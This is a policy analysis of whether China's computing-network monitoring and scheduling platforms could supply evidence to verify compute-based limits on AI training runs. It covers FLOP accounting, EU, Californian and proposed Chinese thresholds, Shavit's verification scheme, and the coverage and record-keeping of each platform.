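# Could China's computing network scheduling platforms verify limits on AI training runs?

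## What a limit on training runs requires an inspector to know

China's integrated national computing network is a state-led programme that connects data centres across the country so that operators can schedule computing work among them, wherever the user is. The government is building it because some capacity sits idle, and because demand is concentrated in the eastern provinces while the land and energy for new data centres are mostly in the west. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026), published in the *People's Daily*, describes this imbalance. The platforms that run the network list computing capacity, dispatch jobs and collect data on use. Those data might also help a regulator or a foreign inspector check that nobody in China trains an AI model with more computation than a rule allows, although the planners did not have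 this purpose in mind.

### How to measure a training run

A training run is the computation that produces or further trains an AI model. A program passes data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The program repeats these steps thousands or millions of times. Training a large model occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

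Engineers and lawmakers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. The total has a practical advantage over a count of chips or days, because 1,000 chips working for 100 days do the same amount of arithmetic as 10,000 identical chips working for ten. It also correlates, imperfectly, with what the finished model can do. The basic formula is:

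training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × time (seconds) × utilisation

Utilisation here means model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations the training needs divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. It is always below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

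Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed at 16-bit precision of about 10^15 FLOP per second, or one PFLOPS (P), the unit used in Chinese capacity statistics. One P running at full speed for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 116,000 P-days, and a run of 10^26 needs ten times as many. Finishing the larger run in 90 days would take roughly 12,900 P at full utilisation, or about 32,000 P if the chips averaged 40% of peak.

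With utilisation set to one, the same formula gives the most computation a cluster can perform. For a cluster of 1,000 P, that is about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. An inspector who knew only that cluster's capacity could rule out that it had broken a 10^26 limit within the year, provided that it was not combined with other clusters. The inspector could not tell from capacity whether a cluster of 30,000 P had broken the limit, because it could do so in a few months or spend the same months answering chatbot queries.

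### The numbers now in law

Several jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, now attach legal duties to a FLOP count, though neither of those two forbids a run of any size. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the EU AI Act's class of models with systemic risk. The count is cumulative, and the Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In its guidance, the Commission put the cost of training a model at this threshold in the tens of millions and said it chose the number to capture the most advanced models.

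California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the copy of the act in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and other material changes. These developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The act also covers a developer who has started a run and intends to use that much computing power, so it can apply long before the run passes 10^26 operations.

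Neither the EU article nor the Californian definition specifies the numerical precision of an operation, although chips perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. An inspector would have to settle on a precision before comparing a legal total with Chinese capacity figures, which normally assume 16-bit arithmetic. California's Department of Technology must also review the state's definition every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under the definition, which suggests the legislature doubted that they always could.

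China appears to have no binding rule that limits training by FLOP or attaches duties to a FLOP count at the time of training. Its first AI safety governance framework, a non-binding document from 2024, came closest. As LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* summarises it, the framework proposed that developers file records for systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", but gave no number. Version 2.0, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* summarises it, grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its application. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

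On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed an export control that includes a threshold for training compute. Companies would need a licence before transferring the core technology of certain large models abroad. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's leading models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the commerce ministry said that it had referred to international practice, and the compute threshold matches both California's and the one in a 2023 US executive order. The public could comment until 15 November. On 20 November, the law firm Akin still described the scope as unsettled in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies must already register such exports beforehand. The proposal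 does not restrict training inside China.

The draft still matters for verification because it would give Chinese officials their own reason to want a reliable FLOP count. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the largest Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP as of 20 October 2026, so a limit at the European number would affect some Chinese developers, while a limit at 10^26 would cover no Chinese model yet released. ChinaTalk also argued that FLOP understates many Chinese models, which activate only a fraction of their parameters for each task, and that parameter count is a better proxy for them. But FLOP has an advantage over parameter count for someone monitoring data centres, because computation takes chip time, which can leave a trace in a platform's records.

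### Monitoring for efficiency and verifying a limit

Chinese officials have monitored data centres for years to promote efficient use. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued with five other bodies, calls for closer monitoring of rack occupancy, the share of installed racks in use. It also calls for stronger justification of new projects in areas where occupancy falls below 50%. Deng Qing of Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which hosts a national test platform for monitoring and scheduling, told Wang and Wu that the monitoring system is the "eyes" of the network and a prerequisite for efficient scheduling.

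Verification means checking a party's claim with evidence that the party could not easily have faked. The same meter reading can be used for scheduling and for verification, but an inspector cannot accept an error large enough to hide a run. A scheduler can tolerate a utilisation figure that is ten points off, or a data centre that reports a day late. The reasons to misreport also differ, since a local government that wants approval for its next data centre has reason to make the existing ones look busy, while a developer hiding a forbidden run wants its chips to look idle, or busy with something else. Platform operators who have learned to distrust inflated figures may therefore have no way to catch deflated ones.

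### Shavit's statement of the task

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gave the first full account of what it would take to verify limits on training runs. Chinchilla is a language model whose training took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper describes a prover, which develops AI systems and wants to show that it follows the rules, and a verifier, which wants to detect violations with high probability. Shavit assumed that the prover may gain from cheating and may have the skill to tamper with its own machines, but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant.

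His design has three parts:

- On the chip, built-in software saves a copy of the portion of the model's weights in memory at random moments, together with a short digital fingerprint of that copy.
- At the data centre, the developer keeps a transcript of every run (the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights), and a joint procedure tests whether training from that transcript would have produced the saved weights.
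- Along the supply chain, governments track chips from the few companies that make them, so that an owner cannot hold an undeclared stock.

Nobody can directly observe that a forbidden training run did not happen. The verifier therefore asks the owner to account for what the chips did, then checks a random sample, much as a financial auditor would.

Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector must sample. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a 30-day run of about 10^25 FLOP. At perfect utilisation, the run occupies about 3.8% of the chips. If each chip saves its weights on average once every ten days, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot after 30 days. A single random inspection therefore finds evidence about 3.6% of the time, and a 90% chance of at least one hit requires a little over 60 inspections a month, or roughly 770 a year.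 Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips, so a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP requires only 60 inspections a year. The 90% chance applies to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, since snapshots from before the threshold are not evidence of a violation.

Shavit estimated that a worldwide stock of ten million faster chips would require 232,000 inspections a year for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

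The paper's division of the task has held up better than its technical proposals. The largest completed model in its table, Google's PaLM, took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a quarter of the present EU threshold, and other researchers have since proposed different methods. Shavit acknowledged that chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that he knew no straightforward way to distinguish a chip training a neural network from one modeling the climate. Some chips would have to stay exempt, so the guarantee would cover only those that the owner submits to monitoring.

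### Five questions for the Chinese platforms

As part of scheduling, Chinese platforms collect registrations, orders and usage data, but not weight snapshots. To use these records as evidence about a limit on training runs, an inspector would need answers to five questions.

1. Is every large cluster visible? In June 2026 the national monitoring system covered 1.37 million P, about 72% of China's AI computing capacity, by Wang and Wu's account. The remainder comes to roughly 530,000 P, more than sixteen times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs at 40% utilisation. Some of the relevant clusters may not be in China at all: according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese frontier training still relies largely on foreign chips, which developers reach through offshore partners.

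2. Who used it? Under a cumulative threshold, one developer's jobs count together even if they ran months apart in different provinces. An inspector needs to know the organisation behind each job, and the name on the rental contract may belong to a reseller. Under a rule like California's, the inspector must also connect a later fine-tuning job to the model that it modifies.

3. How much was computed? Chip numbers and hours give a ceiling. Anything tighter requires an estimate of utilisation, and the measures that data centres commonly keep, such as the share of racks in use or the share of time in which a chip reports that it is busy, are different quantities from MFU.

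4. Was it training? The same chips train models, serve finished models to users and run scientific simulations. If the records cannot separate these, an inspector faces a choice between accusing every busy cluster and accusing none.

5. Are the records true, and may the inspector see them? The answer depends on who is asking. Shavit distinguished domestic oversight, in which a government checks companies on its own territory, from international oversight, in which other governments or an international body do the checking. A Chinese ministry can demand records from a data centre and punish a false entry. For a foreign inspector the Chinese state is itself the prover, and it also controls the platforms that would supply the evidence. Records good enough to catch a dishonest company could still be worth little as proof of the state's own good faith.

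## The platforms, who runs them and how much they cover

Chinese officials and journalists use phrases like "national computing power platform" for several different systems, and English translation makes the names look even more alike. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning ministry, is building one with the National Data Administration, an agency under its supervision. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms, runs another that collects monitoring data from the provinces. MIIT also oversees nodes that connect buyers and sellers of computing power. The three state-owned telecom operators have commercial platforms, and many provinces and cities have built their own. One data centre can report to several of these systems or to none, so adding up their coverage figures would count some chips twice.

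### The planning commission's platform at Pengcheng

The NDRC and the National Data Administration are responsible for the integrated national computing network, and a monitoring and scheduling platform is one of its main parts. For now the platform exists only as the test version at Pengcheng Laboratory. Its monitoring side shows officials where capacity is and how busy it is, and its scheduling side is meant to send work to data centres with room for it. In the *People's Daily* (人民日报) report *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, compared the idea to the electricity grid, where a power station that produces more than its area needs can sell the surplus.

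The platform is new. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) describes it as already operating and monitoring 1,129 computing facilities. That article is a reprint by CCPIT, a trade-promotion body, of a *Global Times* story on the National Data Administration's report for 2025. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* (2026) reports that state television still called it a trial operation in August 2026. On 28 August, the administration announced that more than 20 scheduling bodies, the organisations that place jobs on computing capacity, had formally joined, according to Yicai's (第一财经) *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

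The Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou is a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. An executive of Sugon, which built it, told the *People's Daily* that it was connected to the network's scheduling system. So the network can reach at least one cluster of the size a frontier developer would want, although this one is a shared facility that serves 26 fields, from new materials to drug discovery.

The platform's policy basis is the implementation opinions that the NDRC issued in 2023 (No. 1779), which Shanghai's data bureau (上海市数据局, 2026) also cites for its own platform. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, lists the network as a major project. These documents assign tasks to government departments. They are not statutes with penalties for companies, and the announcements about the Pengcheng platform mention no duty on private firms to connect. Li Chao, an NDRC spokesperson, said in June 2026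 that market forces would play a decisive role in building the network (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). The state's reach is greatest in the eight hubs, the regions that planners chose for concentrated data-centre construction. Wang and Wu describe a monitoring system that covers the ten main clusters inside those hubs and only some capacity elsewhere.

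### The industry ministry's China Computing Power Platform

MIIT's platform combines a marketplace, where companies shop for computing power and AI models, with a monitoring system that gathers data from provincial platforms. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that central and local governments, state-owned enterprises and private investors founded it jointly. The first ten provincial platforms joined in August 2025. They included Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Xinjiang but not Guangdong, Guizhou or Inner Mongolia, all of which contain national hubs. The plan at the time was to connect 20 provinces by the end of 2025 and all 31 by 2028.

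The ministry relied on forms before it automated anything. In January 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization passed on a ministry instruction that gave every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks a week to register on the platform (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). A standard rack is 2.5 kW, so the threshold was 250 kW. A server with eight Nvidia H100s draws about 10 kW, so 250 kW supports about 200 chips, or 200 P. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 P, so a developer would have to spread it over some 160 sites to keep each one below the threshold.

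The NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration also ran a joint national census of facilities as they stood at midnight on 31 March 2025. It covered planned and half-built facilities as well as working ones. Under the Shanghai commission's census notice (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025), companies bore primary responsibility for their entries and could not normally change them afterwards. The census's weakness for an inspector is its age. National capacity grew about 2.5-fold in the following year, by the NDRC's figures, so the census missed most of the chips running by March 2026.

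In January 2026, MIIT's general office ordered a move to automatic data collection. The stated aim is "one ledger" for the whole country's computing resources, according to a summary of the notice in *China Electronics News* (中国电子报, 2026), a newspaper that the ministry supervises. Local authorities and "key computing firms" must begin automated monitoring in two batches, using the China Computing Power Platform system. By the end of 2026, the ministry wants automated data from all 31 provincial-level regions and from those firms, under common standards. The ministry also wants data quality checks and more automated analysis. Officials expect provinces and companies to use the results when they decide what to build.

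The clause on key computing firms matters more to an inspector than the number of provinces, because large AI clusters belong to companies, and a provincial platform covers a cluster only if the company sends the data. The newspaper's summary does not name these firms or give a size threshold or a penalty for refusing. Still, of the documents behind these platforms, the notice comes closest to a general and continuing duty to report. The ministry that issued it also licenses telecom and data-centre businesses, so firms that need those licences have a reason to comply.

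At an industry conference in Langfang, near Beijing, in September 2026, officials announced that the platform had achieved integrated monitoring of the nation's computing power. He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, said the connection of 31 provincial platforms had "advanced in an orderly way" (Zhou 周, 2026, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*). Lin (林, 2026), in an article with the same title, reports that the platform had more than 10,000 registered business users and more than 200 providers. In July 2025, it had just over 1,000 users and about 100 providers.

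On paper, the provincial half of the target was met three months before the deadline and two years ahead of the 2025 plan. But He's wording does not establish that all 31 platforms now send complete data, and a connected provincial platform can still miss data centres in its own province. Neither account gives the number of key firms that report or the capacity in P that the system covers. Lin adds that the next step is to speed up integrated scheduling, so as of September the China Computing Power Platform was mainly a monitoring system with a marketplace.

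### The interconnection nodes

MIIT has a separate scheme to make computing capacity from different owners searchable and usable through common interfaces. Its 2025 action plan for the scheme, *算力互联互通行动计划*, cites the NDRC's 2023 opinions as part of its authority. The ministry wants national, regional and industry platforms in place by the end of 2026, with the leading firms' public computing resources connected to one another. By 2028, it wants standard connections for essentially all of China's public computing power.

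The plan does not define "public", but the word seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers, whether the owner is a state body or a private company. MIIT's commentary, *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025), describes resources with different owners that users can look up and call on, and the plan encourages telecom operators, cloud companies and data centres to sell time on their chips by the card-hour. On this reading, a developer that trains models on its own machines and rents none of them out would fall outside the scheme, even if every target were met.

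The structure, which officials call "1+M+N", has one national node, M regional nodes and N industry nodes. Every computing resource that enters the system receives a compute identifier, a unique code that originates with the national node. According to a notice by the Shanghai commission, *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), all nodes must use the same identifiers, technical standards and trading rules. A regional node registers identifiers, connects buyers with capacity and monitors how that capacity is running. An industry node matches buyers with capacity in a single sector and connects to a regional node. The summary of MIIT's February 2026 notice by the Hong Kong news agency etnet (經濟通), *【ＡＩ】工信部：建設國家算力互聯互通節點，構建國家算力體系* (2026), does not list operational monitoring among the systems that an industry node must build.

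Organisations apply to run a node. The builder needs at least 50 million yuan in registered capital, and the operator needs a telecom licence and three years without a serious mark on its credit record. For owners of computing power, connecting seems to be a business decision. The action plan's language is mostly about encouraging and promoting, and owners who take an identifier gain access to customers. MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes by September 2026, according to the *Economic Information Daily* (经济参考报) in *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). Hubei's regional node, approved in August, opened at a conference in Wuhan, as reported in *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) on Taiwan's United Daily News site (聯合新聞網).

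### The telecom operators

China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom are state-owned companies that own both data centres and the networks between them. Each sells computing power through its own platform, and China Telecom's is called Xirang. The companies run the platforms to win customers and keep machines in use. The platforms operate under ordinary contracts and telecom licences, so other owners of computing power join only if they want to. MIIT's commentary lists the operators' proposals for connecting computing power to their networks among the experiments that led to the action plan.

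According to Wang and Wu, China Mobile's Hubei branch has 27 city-level data centres and 42 computing nodes, some still under construction. Its platform also takes in idle capacity from other owners and manages everything together, so that AI start-ups can rent computing power without buying hardware.

The operators matter for a limit on training because they also build clusters for large models. China Telecom has opened a cluster of about 10,000 Chinese-made chips in the hub around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. HK01 reported that Liu Zhijun, who is responsible for planning the site, said it would cut the training time of a trillion-parameter model from a year to about half a year. If each chip matched an H100, a generous assumption for Chinese chips, half a year at 40% utilisation would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. If a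 developer rented such a cluster, a state-owned company's records would show the developer's name or its reseller's. The operators are also obvious candidates for MIIT's list of key computing firms.

### Provincial and city platforms

Many local governments built scheduling platforms before the ministries had agreed on standards, and the action plan now calls for them to upgrade to the common standards. The data-centre cluster at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has its own system for monitoring and scheduling capacity across several clouds. Shanghai has a city monitoring and scheduling platform and an interconnection platform for the Yangtze River Delta. This matches the national division between the NDRC's platforms and MIIT's, and the Shanghai Communications Administration, which answers to MIIT, handles enquiries about the interconnection platform.

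In June 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and the communications administration invited companies to apply to become the first "ecosystem partners" of the two platforms. Suppliers that pass review must place capacity in the scheduling system, report its type and amount, and serve local users reliably, normally for at least a year. In return, the city introduces them to customers and may offer money or favourable policies. Joining is voluntary and reporting is required only after joining, so a company could hide a cluster from the platforms by not applying, though it would still have to report to the national registry and census.

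Most owners of AI computing capacity in Shanghai appear to have stayed off the city's municipal platform. In January 2026, the platform managed nearly 20,000 P of the city's more than 120,000 P, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026).

### What the coverage figures count

The 72% coverage that Wang and Wu reported in June dates from the spring. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster in English, had already given it in a report on an official conference in April, next to a national total of 1.88 million P for the end of March. Wang and Wu placed the monitoring system at Pengcheng, so the figure belongs to the NDRC's side and not to MIIT's China Computing Power Platform. The other published figures count different things:

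| Date | Capacity | What it counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 (apparently) | 110,000 P | Schedulable on the NDRC side's test platform | About 7% of 1.59 million P nationally | CCPIT |
| January 2026 | Nearly 20,000 P | Under management on Shanghai's municipal platform | About a sixth of the city's 120,000 P | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| Spring 2026 | 1.37 million P | Monitored by the NDRC side's platform | About 72% of 1.88 million P nationally | CGTN |
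| August 2026 | 1.45 million P | Monitored by the NDRC side's platform | Between 56% and 66% nationally | Yicai |
| End of September 2026 | 362,000 P | Gathered on MIIT's national interconnection platform | About 14% of 2.59 million P nationally | United Daily News |

The 110,000 P of schedulable capacity and the 1.37 million P of monitored capacity very probably describe the same platform. CCPIT attributes the schedulable capacity to the national "trial and verification platform", and Yicai uses nearly the same name, in Chinese, for the platform that the scheduling bodies joined. If so, officials could schedule roughly one-twelfth of what they monitored, though the two counts were taken about three months apart. Shanghai's 20,000 P belongs to a city system, and some of it may also appear in the national totals. MIIT's 362,000 P is capacity that owners have brought onto the interconnection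 platform, which does not show that officials can monitor its use or send it jobs.

In these figures, "monitored" means that officials have included a facility's capacity in the system's scope, not necessarily that every chip in the building sends telemetry.

The platform's share of national capacity has fallen since the spring, even though the capacity it monitors has grown. It added 80,000 P between the spring and late August, while national capacity grew by about 300,000 P from the end of March to the end of June alone. National capacity was 2.185 million P at the end of June, according to the *Economic Information Daily*, and 2.592 million P by the end of September. Yicai gave no percentage with its August count of monitored capacity, but the count is 66% of the June total and 56% of the September total. The "over 60%" in the *People's Daily* report of September fits that range. Unmonitored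 capacity rose from about 510,000 P to at least 735,000 P, enough in principle for 23 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

Some of the capacity outside the platform is in the eight hubs, not just in remote provinces. The hubs held more than 80% of national capacity at the end of March, which is at least 1.5 million P. Even if every monitored chip were in a hub, about 130,000 P inside the hubs would have been outside the system. The true number is higher, because the platform also covers some capacity elsewhere. A possible reason is that the platform covers the ten designated clusters within the hubs but not the hubs' other data centres.

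The national total is itself uncertain. United Daily News reported that Han Xia, a senior official of an MIIT advisory committee, said the September 2026 total was 146% higher than a year earlier. That implies about 1.05 million P in September 2025, yet the total for the end of 2025 was 1.59 million P. Capacity would have risen by half in three months and then by only 16% to 19% in each of the next three quarters. Companies may have installed that much hardware in those three months. But officials had just finished a census and may also have started counting existing clusters, in which case the earlier totals left out many chips. An inspector therefore cannot assume that the official total is complete when using it to measure the platforms' coverage.

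### Why officials can monitor far more than they can schedule

Monitoring a data centre requires a data connection and either the owner's agreement or an order from a ministry. The owner gives up some information but keeps control of the machines. Scheduling requires the owner to let an outside platform place work on the machines. Chips must be free at the right time, the price must suit both sides, the software must run on that make of chip, and the network must carry the customer's data there quickly enough. Some technical steps needed for scheduling, such as moving an application between different kinds of chip, were still goals in the 2025 action plan.

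Many owners also have no spare capacity to list. The *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, wrote in November 2026 that the leading internet companies had bought up advanced chips and were running them at full load on model training and AI applications, according to a summary by etnet (經濟通), *【ＡＩ】學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026). The article also said that computing centres built by local government investment firms often bought low- and mid-range chips that cannot keep up with the growth of large models. These centres have spare capacity, but few developers want it because moving their software to unfamiliar chips is expensive.

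In principle, training suits remote scheduling better than most computing work. Zhang Xianghong, who heads a standards group for data infrastructure, told Wang and Wu that large-model training could wait while urgent jobs such as remote surgery went first. But the companies most able to train a frontier model have the least reason to send the job through a state platform.

The gap between the two numbers is a problem for an inspector because platforms have better records of the machines they schedule than of those they only monitor. A platform that places a job must at least record who ordered it and what hardware it needs, while a platform that only monitors may record little more than that a building is busy. The 110,000 P of schedulable capacity is more than three times what the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need, so a developer could use it for the run if it could rent enough in one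 place. But a developer with its own chips doesn't need to rent, and its cluster would appear, at most, in the monitored total.

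## How a job is placed, and what the scheduler learns from it

How much a platform's operator knows about a job depends on how much of the placement the platform handles. The procedure for placing jobs through MIIT's interconnection nodes is public because the Shanghai commission attached the construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), to its call for companies to run industry nodes.

### The workflow at an interconnection node

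The plan divides a node into six systems. In a regional node, companies build the systems that serve the market, and local officials organise the work. The local communications administration, an arm of MIIT, builds the systems that serve the regulator.

| System | Function | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Service centre | Public portal for registration, trading, job dispatch and data distribution | Market |
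| Resource aggregation | Connects to providers' capacity through standard interfaces | Market |
| Selection | Searches for and recommends capacity and network routes | Market |
| Identifier management | Assigns compute identifiers and looks them up | Regulator |
| Operations monitoring | Collects business data in real time | Regulator |
| Security | Scans for vulnerabilities and assesses risks | Not specified |

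Capacity and users come together in five steps:

1. A company with computing power to sell registers at the service centre. The identifier system assigns its capacity a compute identifier. After a filing with the national node, the capacity enters the regional library of identifiers and can go on sale.
2. A company that wants to resell or dispatch other owners' capacity also registers, and must obtain a qualification to do so.
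3. The aggregation system connects to the provider's own systems through a standard interface.
4. A user submits a request to the service centre, which searches the aggregation system for suitable capacity and the selection system for network routes.
5. The node collects monitoring data on four kinds of business (the supply of capacity, platforms, scheduling and applications) and reports them to the national node.

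The plan lists job dispatch among the service centre's functions, but its workflow ends with the search, and the node does not start a program on a machine at any step. Instead, resellers and dispatchers distribute tasks and make sure they run. Cloud companies, telecom operators and the node's own operator can all take this role. These companies would therefore hold the most detailed records of a job, and the regulator would see only what they pass on. The plan does not itemise the business data sent to the national node, so it is unclear whether officials there receive a tenant's name or only totals. The qualification for resellers would at least give an inspector a list of intermediaries to question.

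Splitting the systems between companies and the regulator helps somewhat with verification, because the company that runs the marketplace does not control the system that monitors it. But the regulator's system gets its data through interfaces with the companies' platforms, so a false entry on a platform would reach the regulator too.

### What a compute identifier describes

A compute identifier works like a web address for a block of computing power. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, explains the design in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026). The identifier comes with a standard description of the owner, location, amount of hardware and type of service, such as AI training or cloud desktops. Beijing's draft standard for AI computing centres, *人工智能算力中心建设规范* (2025), adds the industry, data centre, power consumption and network to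 this description.

CAICT's addressing scheme runs from the city through the server to the individual chip. *基于算力标识符的类DNS解析机制研究* (王, 何 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-level method of looking up identifiers, modelled on DNS, the directory that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. If every chip in the country had such an identifier, officials would have something close to the chip register that Shavit's scheme requires.

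The system is far from that. In December 2025, according to CAICT, the national platform held about 1.02 million identifiers from 136 providers, totaling 117,000 P. China has more than 7,000 owners of computing power, so fewer than 2% had joined. The average identifier covered about 0.115 P, roughly a ninth of the capacity of one H100. Many identifiers must therefore stand for something smaller than an AI chip, such as a virtual machine or an ordinary processor, so an inspector could not count chips by counting identifiers.

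The identifier also describes what the provider offers, which may differ from what the customer does with it. A provider can label a cluster "AI training" and rent it to a company that uses it to run a chatbot. CAICT counts both the full set of identifiers and those currently available, so the platform may be able to show when a block of capacity leaves the market, but the identifier alone would not show who took it.

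### Three depths of scheduling

Chinese officials and companies use the word 调度 (scheduling) for services that differ greatly in how involved they are in running a job. The simplest is a catalogue. A broker assigns machines to the customer, and a job scheduler starts the customer's program.

| Depth | What the platform does | What its operator learns | What the operator may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
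| Catalogue | Introduces a buyer to a seller | The hardware on offer and the buyer's request | Whether the two signed a contract, unless they settle payment through the platform |
| Broker | Allocates a block of machines | The tenant, the number and type of machines, and the start and end dates | What the tenant runs |
| Job scheduler | Launches the job itself | The declared job type, the code or container, the machines used and the actual running time | Whether the declaration is true |

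A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 P, or 4,000 servers with eight H100s each. A catalogue might record only a single enquiry for it. A broker would hold a contract for 4,000 servers over 90 days, from which an inspector could calculate a ceiling of about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is above the limit and would justify questions, but the tenant might have used the servers to answer chatbot queries. A job scheduler's records would show whether one program had occupied all 4,000 servers at once or thousands of small programs had shared them.

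Transaction totals are a poor substitute for any of these records. CAICT reports that transactions on Guizhou's provincial scheduling platform passed 10 billion yuan in 2024, but nobody could convert that sum into FLOP without knowing the prices, hardware and hours behind it.

Planners want to move from renting out computers to scheduling jobs, a shift described in the white paper *东数西算算网协同调度业务场景白皮书* by Purple Mountain Laboratories (紫金山实验室) and partners (2025). A customer would submit a container, which packages a program with the software it needs, and the platform would find a machine, run the program and charge for the time. The customer's next job might run in another province on another company's hardware.

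In CAICT's version, each job has a configuration file listing its owner, where it should run and which chips it needs. Each job also has a unique task number, which lets the platform trace it from registration to completion. This would help an inspector greatly, but a long training run may stop and restart many times, and if each restart gets a new number, someone has to link the numbers before adding up the run's FLOP.

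The Sichuan communications society's standard *四川省智算中心计算资源调度实施规范* (2025), which China Mobile's Sichuan branch helped to draft, covers scheduling in the province's AI computing centres. Under the standard, one scheduler allocates work across clusters and regions, and others start the jobs on individual machines and report their status. A logging system collects scheduling decisions, job records and faults for later audit. The logs are useful only if the operator keeps them, but the standard sets no minimum period for doing so.

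The files behind a log may not last as long as the log. In Purple Mountain Laboratories' design for training jobs, the platform frees up space when training ends by deleting the training data, the program and its temporary files, and then moves the finished model to storage the customer has chosen. Customers would want this, but Shavit's method depends on the developer keeping the training data. An inspector who came after the deletion would find a log entry but little to check it against.

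### How the operators' platforms handle jobs

China Telecom's Xirang platform combines several depths of scheduling under one name. According to its cloud company, Tianyi Cloud (天翼云), Xirang has three main products:

- The interconnection platform finds suppliers across the country for customers who need a certain region, chip or price. This is mainly a broker's job.
- The one-stop platform gives customers tools to train, fine-tune and run models on Tianyi Cloud's machines, and it launches their jobs.
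- The acceleration platform sells computing power to customers who have built their own development systems and need only the hardware.

At a 2024 conference in Nanjing, Hu Jianfeng, who heads the Xirang product line, described three ways of scheduling work across providers, one of which dispatches individual jobs (Tianyi Cloud, 2024).

Tianyi Cloud's instructions for creating a training job show what the operator learns at the deepest level. The customer chooses one of seven model categories, such as computer vision or language, and enters the dataset's size in gigabytes. The customer also selects a container image, a software framework, a server type and the number of servers, then supplies the command that starts the program. The main fields do not include the number of parameters or the expected FLOP.

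Some of these entries are more reliable than others. The platform knows the number of servers because it assigns them, and in the company's guide to training on several machines, it passes that number to the program itself. The model category helps the platform recommend hardware, so a customer may lose little by picking the wrong one. The start command in the guide's example runs a file called "pretrain_gpt.py", which would be a strong hint to an inspector, but customers can name their files as they like and upload their own container images.

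At the time of those instructions, customers could pay for such a job only by usage. A developer planning a run of several weeks would more likely reserve machines. According to its guide, Tianyi Cloud's training service offers a shared cluster, a reserved quota within it, or an exclusive cluster, for which the guide recommends at least eight servers. All customers must verify their identity under China's real-name rules, so the company knows who holds the account, but it may not know whose model the account holder is training.

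Customers of the acceleration platform can also bring their own scheduler. Tianyi Cloud then acts as a broker with some ability to monitor its hardware, and the customer keeps the job records. A company that trains frontier models is more likely to do this than a start-up that needs a ready-made training tool.

China Mobile calls its system the "computing and network brain" (算网大脑). CAICT describes it, like Xirang, as a service that connects other owners' capacity to the operator's own pool and dispatches work across both. China Unicom and the other two operators each have a trial network for this purpose. CAICT gives combined figures for the three networks: more than 60 outside suppliers, over 60,000 P of capacity, more than 7 million users and more than 16 million card-hours (a card-hour is one AI chip working for one hour).

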